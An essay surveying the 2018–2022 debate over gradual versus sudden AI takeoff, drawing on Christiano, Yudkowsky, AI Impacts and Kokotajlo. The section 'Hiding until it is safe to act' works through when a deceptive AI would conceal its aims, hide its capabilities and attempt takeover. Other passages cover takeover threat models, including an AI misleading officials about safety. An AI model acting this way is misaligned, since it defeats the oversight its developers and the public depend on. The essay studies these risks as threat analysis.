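# Why smooth AI trends may not rule out a sudden takeoff: the arguments of 2020–2022 and the evidence since

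## The dispute over gradual and sudden AI progress, 2018–2022

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as humans to being far more useful. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have long disagreed about how abrupt it will be. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that the transition would take decades, against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, restated the gradual view in the form that most later critics have tried to answer.

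In a *gradual takeoff*, weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest AI arrives. A *hard takeoff* lasts hours to months and begins in a world that AI has changed little. Both sides expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do, and then to go well beyond it.

How to prepare depends on whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. Alexander points out that in a gradual takeoff, developers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to notice that something is happening. In a sudden takeoff, researchers must have their alignment methods ready beforehand, because they will have no chance to learn from failures in the actual systems.

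By the early 2020s, gradualists could point to a record of AI progress that looked mostly smooth. Their opponents have replied that a smooth record does not rule out a jump, and have also made the stronger claim that a jump is likely. Finding one technology that leapt ahead of its trend establishes that such leaps are possible, but gives only slight reason to expect one in AI.

### Christiano's argument and its test

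In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) described the disagreement as being about the years before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. His opponents, as he understood them, imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

His argument has two premises. It is easier to build a worse version of something than to build the thing itself, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a better one. If a laboratory can build an extremely powerful system in a given year, it or a competitor could probably have built a cruder one earlier. The cruder system would have been very valuable to its owner, so somebody would have built it and put it to work. The powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors had been changing for some time.

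Few people reject the premise about worse versions outright. Yudkowsky granted that one can always find some precursor by looking hard enough, but he denied that a precursor containing most of the technology must have a comparable share of the effect. Most of the later argument has been about this second point.

Christiano also reviewed the arguments he knew for a fast takeoff, and he answered several by saying that a cruder system would come first. AGI will improve itself, he argued, but a cruder AGI will first improve itself more slowly. Enlarging a trained model might produce a leap, but someone will already have trained a cruder model. These replies work only if the cruder system is useful enough for someone to bother with it, which is the point in dispute. He thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument against him, but he called it a weak analogy because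 evolution was not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his pattern. He added that he probably did not yet understand the core intuitions behind the opposing view.

To make the claim checkable, Christiano defined takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So Christiano was predicting a period of growth far outside modern experience, followed by even faster growth. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

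Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence relevant to the future of AI, applied such a test to estimates of past world output. He looked for doublings in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the records are so sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this test. The older exception coincides roughly with the beginning of agriculture, which is a problem for gradualists who compare AI with the agricultural revolution. However, that doubling took six thousand years, so it was not sudden in the ordinary sense. The test measures how sharply growth accelerates relative to its earlier pace, even if that pace was very slow.

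### Why "slow" may be fast by the calendar

Christiano's word "slow" has caused much confusion. Kokotajlo notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test within a few years would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

A worked example shows how little time this may take. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at a little over 1.

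| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output follows a regular curve throughout, but total output grows by about 98% over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this world narrowly fails Christiano's test. It would pass if AI output grew slightly less than threefold a year, and would fail by a wider margin if AI output grew faster than threefold. A steady technical trend can therefore produce a "fast" takeoff by the output test without any jump in the technology. Even in a takeoff that only just passes, within about four years the economy can go from growing 2% a year to doubling every year.

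A gradual takeoff may even finish earlier than a hard one, because weak AI that is already useful can help with AI research. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes early systems that speed research up a little and later, nearly human-level systems that do the vast majority of it, so that the last stages take much less time than one would naively expect. In a hard takeoff, weak AI gives little such help, so the breakthrough may come later, though more abruptly. For this reason, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead of "slow" and "fast".

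### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano appealed to the track record of technology, and AI Impacts tried to measure it. The group measures a *discontinuity* by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived ahead of schedule. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of 100 years or more large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

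AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve contained at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, the most famous of these, brought roughly seven thousand years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. AI Impacts had picked its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are loose upper limits on how often ordinary trends jump. Even in this selected group, large, robust jumps averaged about one per trend per thousand years.

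The few AI trends in the survey showed no large jumps. Between 1984 and 2018, ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 success in an image-recognition contest drew wide attention to the method, did not produce a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

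Whether a data point counts as a jump depends on the trend one expected. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But Grace (2020) observed in *Discontinuous progress in history* that Royal Navy ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

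Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the quantity measured. In 1919 two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the average speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts scores this as a jump of 351 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. But the airspeed record shows no jump of more than ten years at that date. Grace explains that airplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903 but had lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, many years of gains in speed appeared in the Atlantic record at once. This case favors the modest reply to gradualism, because steady progress on one measure produced a sudden change on another. An observer of both trends could also have tracked the cause.

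The survey leaves out cases where a quantity goes from zero to something, as when a factory makes its first scooter. Some people think AGI will be like that, a new kind of thing with no earlier trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that a new technology that matters should also change some broader quantity with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group found none of the arguments for a large jump near AGI convincing, but called the question open. That seems a fair reading of the evidence it had. The record supports a low starting probability for a jump in any given trend, though a specific reason to think AI is different could justify a higher one.

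### The people and the main texts

Those who argued for such a reason worked mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They were Yudkowsky, its co-founder; Nate Soares, who then ran it; and Rob Bensinger. Between September and November 2021, they and several colleagues debated the question with outside researchers in chat rooms. The outside researchers in these debates, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, included Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center; Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy; Richard Ngo of OpenAI; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

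Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on 14 September, and the two then debated it directly. According to MIRI's summary of the two positions, Christiano held that the essential technology for AGI already existed in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that steady increases in computing power would raise its impact gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that the path to it was hard to predict, and that once found it would probably lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world. He denied that world output would double over any four-year interval before such systems arrived, and expected the economy to stay near its usual trend until the world abruptly ended.

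MIRI began publishing the transcripts in November 2021, and its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) dates the last of them to 28 February 2022. Two shorter and more widely read statements followed that summer. Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), dated 5 June, listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* introduced the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new domains while its alignment does not. Soares had published that post by 12 July, when he referred to it in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Bensinger later wrote, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, that an AGI capable of science and engineering would probably far outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)".

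Kokotajlo did not fit wholly into either camp. His historical check had supplied evidence for the gradual side, but he put the chance of a hard takeoff at around 70%, roughly the reverse of Christiano's odds. He also objected to using world output as the measure, because humans could lose the ability to change course well before growth accelerates.

### Four things that can be smooth

People who call AI progress smooth may be referring to the inputs to AI development, the training loss, performance on tasks, or AI's effect on the world. The inputs are money, researchers, data and, above all, computing power.

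*Loss* is the number that training reduces. A language model learns by predicting text. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, giving the right piece a probability of 1/8 produces a loss of 3 at that step, a probability of 1/4 produces a loss of 2, and a probability of 1 produces a loss of 0.

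A *scaling law* is a fitted formula by which loss falls predictably as computing power, data or model size grows. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is computing power, *E* is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and *A* and α are constants fitted to past training runs. Take α = 0.05 for illustration. Each tenfold increase in computing power then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, whether the increase is from 1 unit to 10 or from a million to ten million. Researchers usually plot such laws on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. With both axes drawn this way, the loss above the floor falls along a straight line. The line looks unhurried, though every step to the right along it costs ten times as much as the one before.

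The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but not the loss at which the model will be able to debug a program or design an experiment. Task performance therefore has to be measured separately, and its curve can have a different shape. The effect on the world is even less directly tied to loss, since it also depends on what people use the systems for, what regulators permit, and whether a system can do enough of a job to be worth using. In much the same way, Atlantic crossing speed jumped in 1919 while airspeed rose gradually.

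Christiano's test is about AI's effect on the world, but the scaling laws that gradualists often cite describe loss. A smooth loss curve implies a gradual takeoff only if performance changes smoothly with loss and the world's response follows performance. Advocates of hard takeoff who cite a sudden gain on a single task also need to show that the gain would matter outside the laboratory, because many such gains have changed very little there.

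## How smooth technical progress can have sudden effects

Yudkowsky thought that a precursor could contain most of a technology and still have little of its effect. He explained why in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains a transcript of their September debate and the commentary he wrote beforehand.

His explanation divides the path from a design to its effects into two steps. Technology, meaning the design and the computing power behind it, gives a system its cognition, or what it can work out. Cognition then has some impact on the world. If *T* stands for the technology, *f* for the relation between technology and cognition, and *g* for the relation between cognition and impact, then

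impact = *g*(*f*(*T*))

A small improvement in *T* changes the impact by roughly that improvement times the slope of *f* times the slope of *g*. If either relation has a very steep stretch, a small improvement there can have a very large effect, even if *T* has been growing smoothly.

Suppose engineers improve a design by one point a year and cognition rises in step with it. If a task yields nothing until cognition reaches 96 points and its full value from then on, the one-point improvement from 95 to 96 takes the design from worthless to fully valuable at that task. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a more vivid example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

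The same chain can also flatten a jump. If firms take ten years to adopt any new tool, a sudden invention will show up in economic output as a decade of gradual growth. Yudkowsky thinks world output tends to return to its trend in this way, even when the changes beneath it are sudden. So a smooth curve at one end of the chain is weak evidence that progress at the other end is smooth.

Yudkowsky described his scenarios as "non-ruled-out models" in which a precursor has 95% of the code but far less than 95% of the effect. One coherent model of this kind refutes the claim that smooth technical progress *must* have smooth results. However, it doesn't show how likely AI is to behave that way, and Christiano had never claimed that a fast takeoff was impossible. Showing that a jump is likely requires evidence that small technical advances often have large effects, or a reason to expect this in AI.

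### The Wright Flyer, Bitcoin and Amazon

Yudkowsky drew his evidence from the history of invention and business. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He asked where one could find an earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and that, a year before Bitcoin, handled a tenth as many transactions. He also asked for an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

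The Flyer does illustrate a threshold, since a powered aircraft is of little use until it can stay up under control. At this threshold, a small technical improvement produces a new capability, but not necessarily a large effect on the world. The first airplane had almost no effect on how people traveled or fought. Airplanes improved for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic nonstop, so anyone watching for large effects had plenty of warning.

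Similarly, if Yudkowsky is right that no near-copy of Bitcoin came before it, its design crossed a threshold that earlier designs had not. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes cryptocurrency in 2010 as small and hard to use, and dates its arrival as "the next big thing" to around 2020. So even the working version had a tiny effect at first, which grew over a decade.

Amazon seems to illustrate how a small advantage can lead to concentration. A shop's value depends on its share of customers, and a shop that is slightly better than its rivals may end up with nearly all of them. Similarly, an AI developer with a small lead might take most of the gains. But Amazon took many years to grow, so its example is not a reason to expect those gains to come suddenly.

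All three examples support the claim that contributing a share of the ideas does not guarantee a similar share of the effect, but none of them involved a large, abrupt change in the world. Nuclear weapons are a better example of such a change, and so perhaps is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, on which Yudkowsky relied more heavily. He also picked his examples because they fit his argument. He said he had trouble thinking of a clear counterexample, but he accepted that some industries with many competitors, such as chipmaking, do advance through the sum of small improvements. A large part of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether AI resembles chipmaking or the Wright brothers' workshop.

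### Hiding until it is safe to act

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI's behavior changes suddenly even though its abilities improve gradually. The AI has aims that its developers would stop it from pursuing, and it slowly gets better at hiding its actions. When it can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions, it still does nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, but it strikes once it can conceal everything.

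A small calculation shows why, if we treat concealment as a probability of going unnoticed. Call this probability *p*. Let success be worth 1 to the AI, getting caught cost it 9, and doing nothing be worth 0. The expected value of acting is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. At *p* = 0.89, acting is worth −0.1, so the AI waits. At *p* = 0.91, acting is worth +0.1, so it acts. A gain of two percentage points has turned consistent good behavior into an attempt to take over. More generally, if getting caught costs *c* times what success is worth, the AI acts only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). A cost of 19 puts the threshold at 0.95 and a cost of 99 puts it at 0.99.

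Developers who tracked only the AI's behavior would see no attempts for years and then one that was likely to succeed. They would do better to measure its ability to conceal things, which rises steadily in this example. But an AI may have reason to hide its abilities too. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best strategy is to wait a year while pretending to be less capable than it is, so economic growth looks disappointing just before the disaster.

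The calculation assumes that the AI has such aims, weighs the consequences rationally, and knows *p* accurately. If it often misjudges *p*, it won't always start acting exactly at the threshold. Suppose *p* is actually 0.85 but some copies of the AI believe it is 0.92. Those copies will act, and developers will catch about 15% of them. A company that runs the AI many thousands of times would then probably see failed attempts before *p* reached 0.9.

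If the penalties for small deceptions are mild, such deceptions should also appear well before any bid for power and serve as warnings. An AI that loses only 1 by getting caught will act once *p* passes 0.5, and one that loses 0.25 will act once *p* passes 0.2.

Yudkowsky expected early signs but doubted that they would help. He thought that when an AI first learned to avoid actions its operators would flag, they would most likely be pleased that it knew what they considered bad. If they were alarmed instead, he expected them to try to align it and fail, and somebody else to go ahead anyway. This is a forecast about institutions and the difficulty of alignment, so someone could accept the whole argument about thresholds and still reject it.

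### Why world output might stay on trend

Christiano's test of takeoff speed relies on world output, but Yudkowsky expected output to give no warning, mostly because of regulation. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the remaining time getting permission to sell it. If permission takes two years, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the whole process by a little over 0.1%.

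Yudkowsky similarly argued that a company could end the world with technology that could also produce a true self-driving car, a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He added that governments already forgo large gains by restricting migration and housebuilding, and he expected AIs that build houses to run into the same laws. He saw Bitcoin as an exception that became huge because it evaded regulators for long enough. On this view, weaker AI needs permission to do most of the things that would raise output, but an AI capable of taking over could do so without permission.

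Christiano said that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some places might be unwilling to build them, but that it was improbable that nobody would. This seems a strong reply to the claim that regulation will hold output on trend indefinitely, because one large country that allowed rapid building could raise world output. It is a weaker reply to the claim that regulation will delay the effects by several years, and a few years might be long enough for a hard takeoff.

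In 2020, Kokotajlo made a broader case that depends less on regulation, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He focused on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would lead to both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and may take different amounts of time to happen once AI has those abilities.

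For example, suppose AI that could speed up the world economy arrives in year 0 but takes five years to spread widely enough to do so. AI that could take over arrives in year 2 and needs one year to do it. People then lose control in year 3, two years before growth accelerates, even though the AI that could speed up growth arrived first.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why a takeover might need less time. An AI that guides a political faction from behind the scenes could be worth running at a million dollars a day. By contrast, an AI that speeds up the whole economy may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies may have to design new products and build factories before it has much effect. A hostile AI might not need to seize power at first. If it persuaded officials that a faulty safety method had worked, it would benefit from delay. He also considered a cold war in which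 rival powers keep their best AI research off the market, and AI persuasion tools that damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer deal with the problem.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo thought people elsewhere had by then lost most of their chance to prevent European dominance. But he called the analogy far from perfect and warned against relying on it heavily. He also accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. He concluded that output is only loosely connected to what matters.

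Such lags have some support in economics. A comment on the copy of Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the forum LessWrong quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo. These required costly restructuring, and Aghion and Howitt argue that such a technology may at first lower output and productivity.

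In the same discussion, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better version existed. In the example above, growth would speed up before the loss of control if growth-raising AI took less than three years to spread instead of five. The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly AI spreads compared with how quickly it improves, and in 2021 there was little direct evidence on either.

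None of this is evidence that AI's abilities will jump. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI systems are extremely profitable, people have plenty of smaller failures to learn from, and everyone is already alarmed. World growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at around 30%. This would fail Christiano's output test, though people would have had years of notice. Kokotajlo preferred to judge takeoff by the warnings people get, their awareness of the risk, the variety of AI systems, the number of projects near the lead, and how strange the world has become by the crucial period.

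A commenter discussing *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado's essay on AI's economic impact, drew the same distinction. The commenter argued that barriers to adoption are a reason to expect a gradual takeoff without much economic effect, but don't make a discontinuity more likely. Slow adoption does make one part of a hard takeoff more likely, which is that AI will have changed the world little beforehand. But it gives no reason to think that progress from human-level AI to far stronger AI will take only months.

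### Slower versions and crowded fields

When Yudkowsky pressed him on precursors, Christiano said he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. His claim was that whatever the world-ending AI does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If that AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done so first. The same argument applies to the system that needs a month, and so on back to systems that would need years.

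Christiano's answer avoids the objection about Bitcoin and Amazon, because it no longer assumes similar designs have similar effects. It is persuasive for anything that comes in degrees, such as speed, cost or reliability. An AI that takes ten hours to write a program is still useful, even if a better one takes an hour. But some actions have no slower version. In the concealment example, an AI with a 0.85 chance of going unnoticed does nothing, rather than carrying out a slower takeover. The answer therefore works only if weaker forms of the dangerous ability are useful or visible, which is plausible for research and engineering but less certain for deception.

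He also had to explain why anyone would build each of the weaker systems, and he pointed to competition. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI. With so many competitors, he thought, the leading projects would already have made the easy improvements, so it should be hard for anyone to get far ahead. He saw AlphaGo, the Go program that Yudkowsky often cited, as an example of what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard.

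Yudkowsky replied that the total amount of money matters less than where it goes. People spent a great deal on traveling machines before the Wright Flyer, and on military research before the first nuclear reactor, but little of that money went to the Flyer or the reactor. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are things that people could find out but few yet know. If the path to AGI depends on a secret, one group might spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, even while the rest of the industry spends far more on something else. Yudkowsky could imagine AGI coming instead from the work that attracts the most money, but he objected to Christiano's treating this as the default.

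Competition makes large gaps less likely on a path that everyone can see, but it has much less effect if nobody knows which path leads to AGI. Christiano thought this was a minor worry because the systems companies were already selling used, in his words, "all the same stuff" as the technology that would lead to AGI. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be a strange prototype outside the main line of development.

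Christiano also named conditions under which his argument would fail. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day began to. This second condition complicates the dispute over regulation, because rules that kept AI out of AI research could cause a sudden jump once somebody ignored them, while rules that kept it out of housing and medicine would mainly delay its economic effects.

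### What a smooth record can count for

Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had taken people with gradualist views by surprise. He answered that Yudkowsky could not say this unless Yudkowsky's own view had predicted something different in advance. If a prototype can end the world without warning, Christiano argued, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning too.

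Yudkowsky did not accept this, partly because he expected regulation to keep such products off the market. He also thought the fatal system would be the first to cross some threshold, so people would learn little about it from earlier products. Christiano was willing to believe there might be no early test of their disagreement. But he said that Yudkowsky should not, in that case, claim credit for his worldview's "great predictions".

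*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* records a similar exchange about metrics. Yudkowsky asked what it could mean to be a gradualist about abilities that have no known relation to the smooth curves. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He offered to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its score on any existing benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were wrong.

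Probability theory supports Christiano here. Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance of a hard takeoff. If hard takeoff is true, they think there is a 60% chance that the next ten years of AI progress will look smooth, and if gradual takeoff is true, a 90% chance. After ten smooth years, the probability of a hard takeoff should fall to

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.9) = 0.25

If they instead think a smooth decade is equally likely either way, the probability stays at one in three. So someone who says hard takeoff predicts nothing distinctive before the end doesn't have to lower their probability of it after smooth years, but they also can't raise it when a Go program surprises people. To count surprises as evidence for hard takeoff, they must have given surprises a higher probability than gradualists did, and then they have to lower their probability of hard takeoff a little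 each time nothing surprising happens.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes how this issue came up again after ChatGPT. Some people who expected a fast takeoff said they would never have counted ChatGPT as evidence for a slow one, because they had always expected governments to keep such AI from bringing innovations to housing or medicine. That position is consistent, but it also means that slow economic growth cannot count as evidence for a fast takeoff, because governments could hold growth down in the same way during a gradual one.

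Yudkowsky did name something that would count against his view. He said that 10% growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true, although his own model did not rule it out. More importantly, a theory that predicts little about the years before a threshold may still be true, but the case for it then has to rest on evidence about the threshold itself, such as what is known about how general intelligence works.

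*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also places the burden of proof on people who predict a sudden change. Someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs more evidence to believe that a huge cliff lies just ahead than to believe that the slope continues. Even if they had already come across three cliffs, they shouldn't assume by default that a bigger one lies within the next mile. Yudkowsky disliked arguments of this form. He imagined an opposite essay that assumed a fast takeoff by default and then showed, one by one, that the arguments for a slow takeoff might fail.

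He was right that a default needs support, though AI Impacts' survey provides some, since it found that large jumps are rare. He also pointed out that Christiano's forecast is quite specific. It requires an AI general enough to double world output in four years, adoption fast enough to achieve this, and no AI capable of ending the world until those four years are over. That specificity is a good reason to doubt the output test but a weaker reason to doubt gradual takeoff in the broader sense, because AI could transform several industries and alarm many governments without doubling world output.

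## The argument that general intelligence has a threshold

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold came from human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. He took this as a sign of a *generality threshold*, a point past which one set of cognitive abilities works across almost all domains. If AI has to cross such a threshold, its computing power and training loss could change smoothly while its range of abilities widens abruptly. That widening would matter far more than a sudden gain on a single task such as arithmetic.

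### From handaxes to nuclear plants

The argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano starts from human evolution. Not very many genes separate humans from chimpanzees, and the ones humans gained spread through natural selection because they helped our ancestors chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other. None spread because it helped with metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet people can do both, along with the chemistry and heat engineering that a nuclear plant also needs. So a small addition to a brain adapted to chimpanzee life must have opened up many domains at once, including some that did not exist yet. Yudkowsky concluded that some possible designs for a mind have this property, and that AI developers may come across one.

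Yudkowsky thought evolution could not have produced general intelligence by adding one skill at a time, because no animal would have faced selection for each skill that a nuclear plant requires. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a transcript from the same month, he recalled an earlier argument with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each domain. Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex".

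Yudkowsky explained this by saying that different problems have more in common than they appear to. A system that drives red cars well can also drive blue ones, even if nobody trained it on blue cars. He believed that chipping a handaxe and proving a theorem overlap in a similar way, though less obviously. He called the shared part a core, and in a later conversation with Ngo he described it as much simpler than the large brain that contains it. He argued that a simple pattern can carry over to situations that only weakly resemble the ones it came from.

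Yudkowsky never specified the core in any detail. He said he had had little luck explaining it, and he thought publishing a correct theory of how to build AGI would be harmful. Ngo pressed him for successful advance predictions from a closely related theory, that capable minds weigh outcomes by value and probability. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimization anyone has, so people have to reason from those. That may be true, but two examples fit many different theories. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, wrote in the follow-up discussion with Bensinger that the main disagreement seemed to be about the shape of the space of possible minds, and used the phrase "pit of generality". If there is such a pit, a search through possible minds that comes near its edge slides to the bottom, whereas on a gentle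 slope it could stop halfway.

Bensinger restated the argument in 2023. He defined general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected for either. Since GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions, he set his threshold at AI that can do science and engineering as well as people. He gave several reasons for expecting such an AI to pass humans almost at once. People can hold only a few things in mind and struggle to multiply even fairly small numbers in their heads. Evolution never tuned their brains for science, but engineers can tune an AI for it and run it on more hardware. Bensinger thought any one of several such advantages might be enough, and that it would take a coincidence for AI to stay near the human level for years.

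The comparison with chimpanzees does not directly support this expectation, because it is about whether generality arrives abruptly, while Bensinger's list is about how long AI stays near the human level afterwards. An AI could broaden gradually for ten years and then pass human scientists within months, or it could become general in one step and remain slow and expensive for a long time. The claim that any one advantage might be enough is also hasty, since computers have had perfect arithmetic and enormous memories for decades without being able to choose a good research question.

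The human case shows that a widely general mind is possible and that undirected evolution produced one. But Yudkowsky's claim that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" is not a measurement, and human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. The species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct, so comparing humans with chimpanzees leaves out the intermediate stages. Our ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built a city. The change looks more gradual when those ancestors are included, although progress over the last ten thousand years was still extremely fast by evolutionary standards.

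### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be. His reply relies on the general pattern that what a process optimizes for tends to improve steadily, while other things can change very quickly as side effects. On this view, the ability to build technology was a side effect of selection for reproduction.

He added a point about probability. Suppose his story has probability *s* before we look at the human case, and that if it is true, a jump like the human one would happen even without any threshold in intelligence. Then the jump had at least probability *s* in a world without a threshold, and at most probability 1 in a world with one. Seeing it can therefore multiply the odds of a threshold by at most

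1/*s*

Suppose someone initially gives a threshold a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If *s* is 1/3, the human case can raise those odds to at most 3 to 4, or about 43%. If *s* is 1/20, it can raise them to at most 20 to 4, or about 83%.

So much depends on how plausible Christiano's story was in advance. Yudkowsky thought that theories which explain away the few awkward data points usually don't deserve much prior probability. He called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason for AI to differ from evolution without showing that the difference produces a smooth curve. He argued that a small change to an animal adapted to chimpanzee tasks produced something that generalizes far more widely, and that this is evidence about the designs themselves, whatever evolution was selecting for. He conceded that if developers aim for generality, we should expect its curve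 "to look at least somewhat different".

After this concession, both sides accept that a widely general design exists, which leaves the familiar disagreement about whether weaker, useful designs come before it. If half of the core of general intelligence is useless, developers who fund only useful systems will have no partial version to fund.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply, but reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result. The related discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* also asks whether developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If they overlook one for years, capabilities could jump when somebody finally tries it, even though developers were trying to make their AIs useful all along.

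A commenter there thought that what a search selects for matters more than how thorough it is. Evolution selects changes for their immediate effect on fitness, and culture brought little immediate benefit, whereas developers select changes for their usefulness, and culture is useful. The commenter would therefore expect a continuous takeoff even if developers were as poor at optimizing as evolution. This argument is convincing for changes that bring quick benefits. But a company that judges every idea by next month's test scores could, like evolution, pass over a design that needs a hundred times more computing power before it beats the existing one.

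### Whether culture explains the human jump

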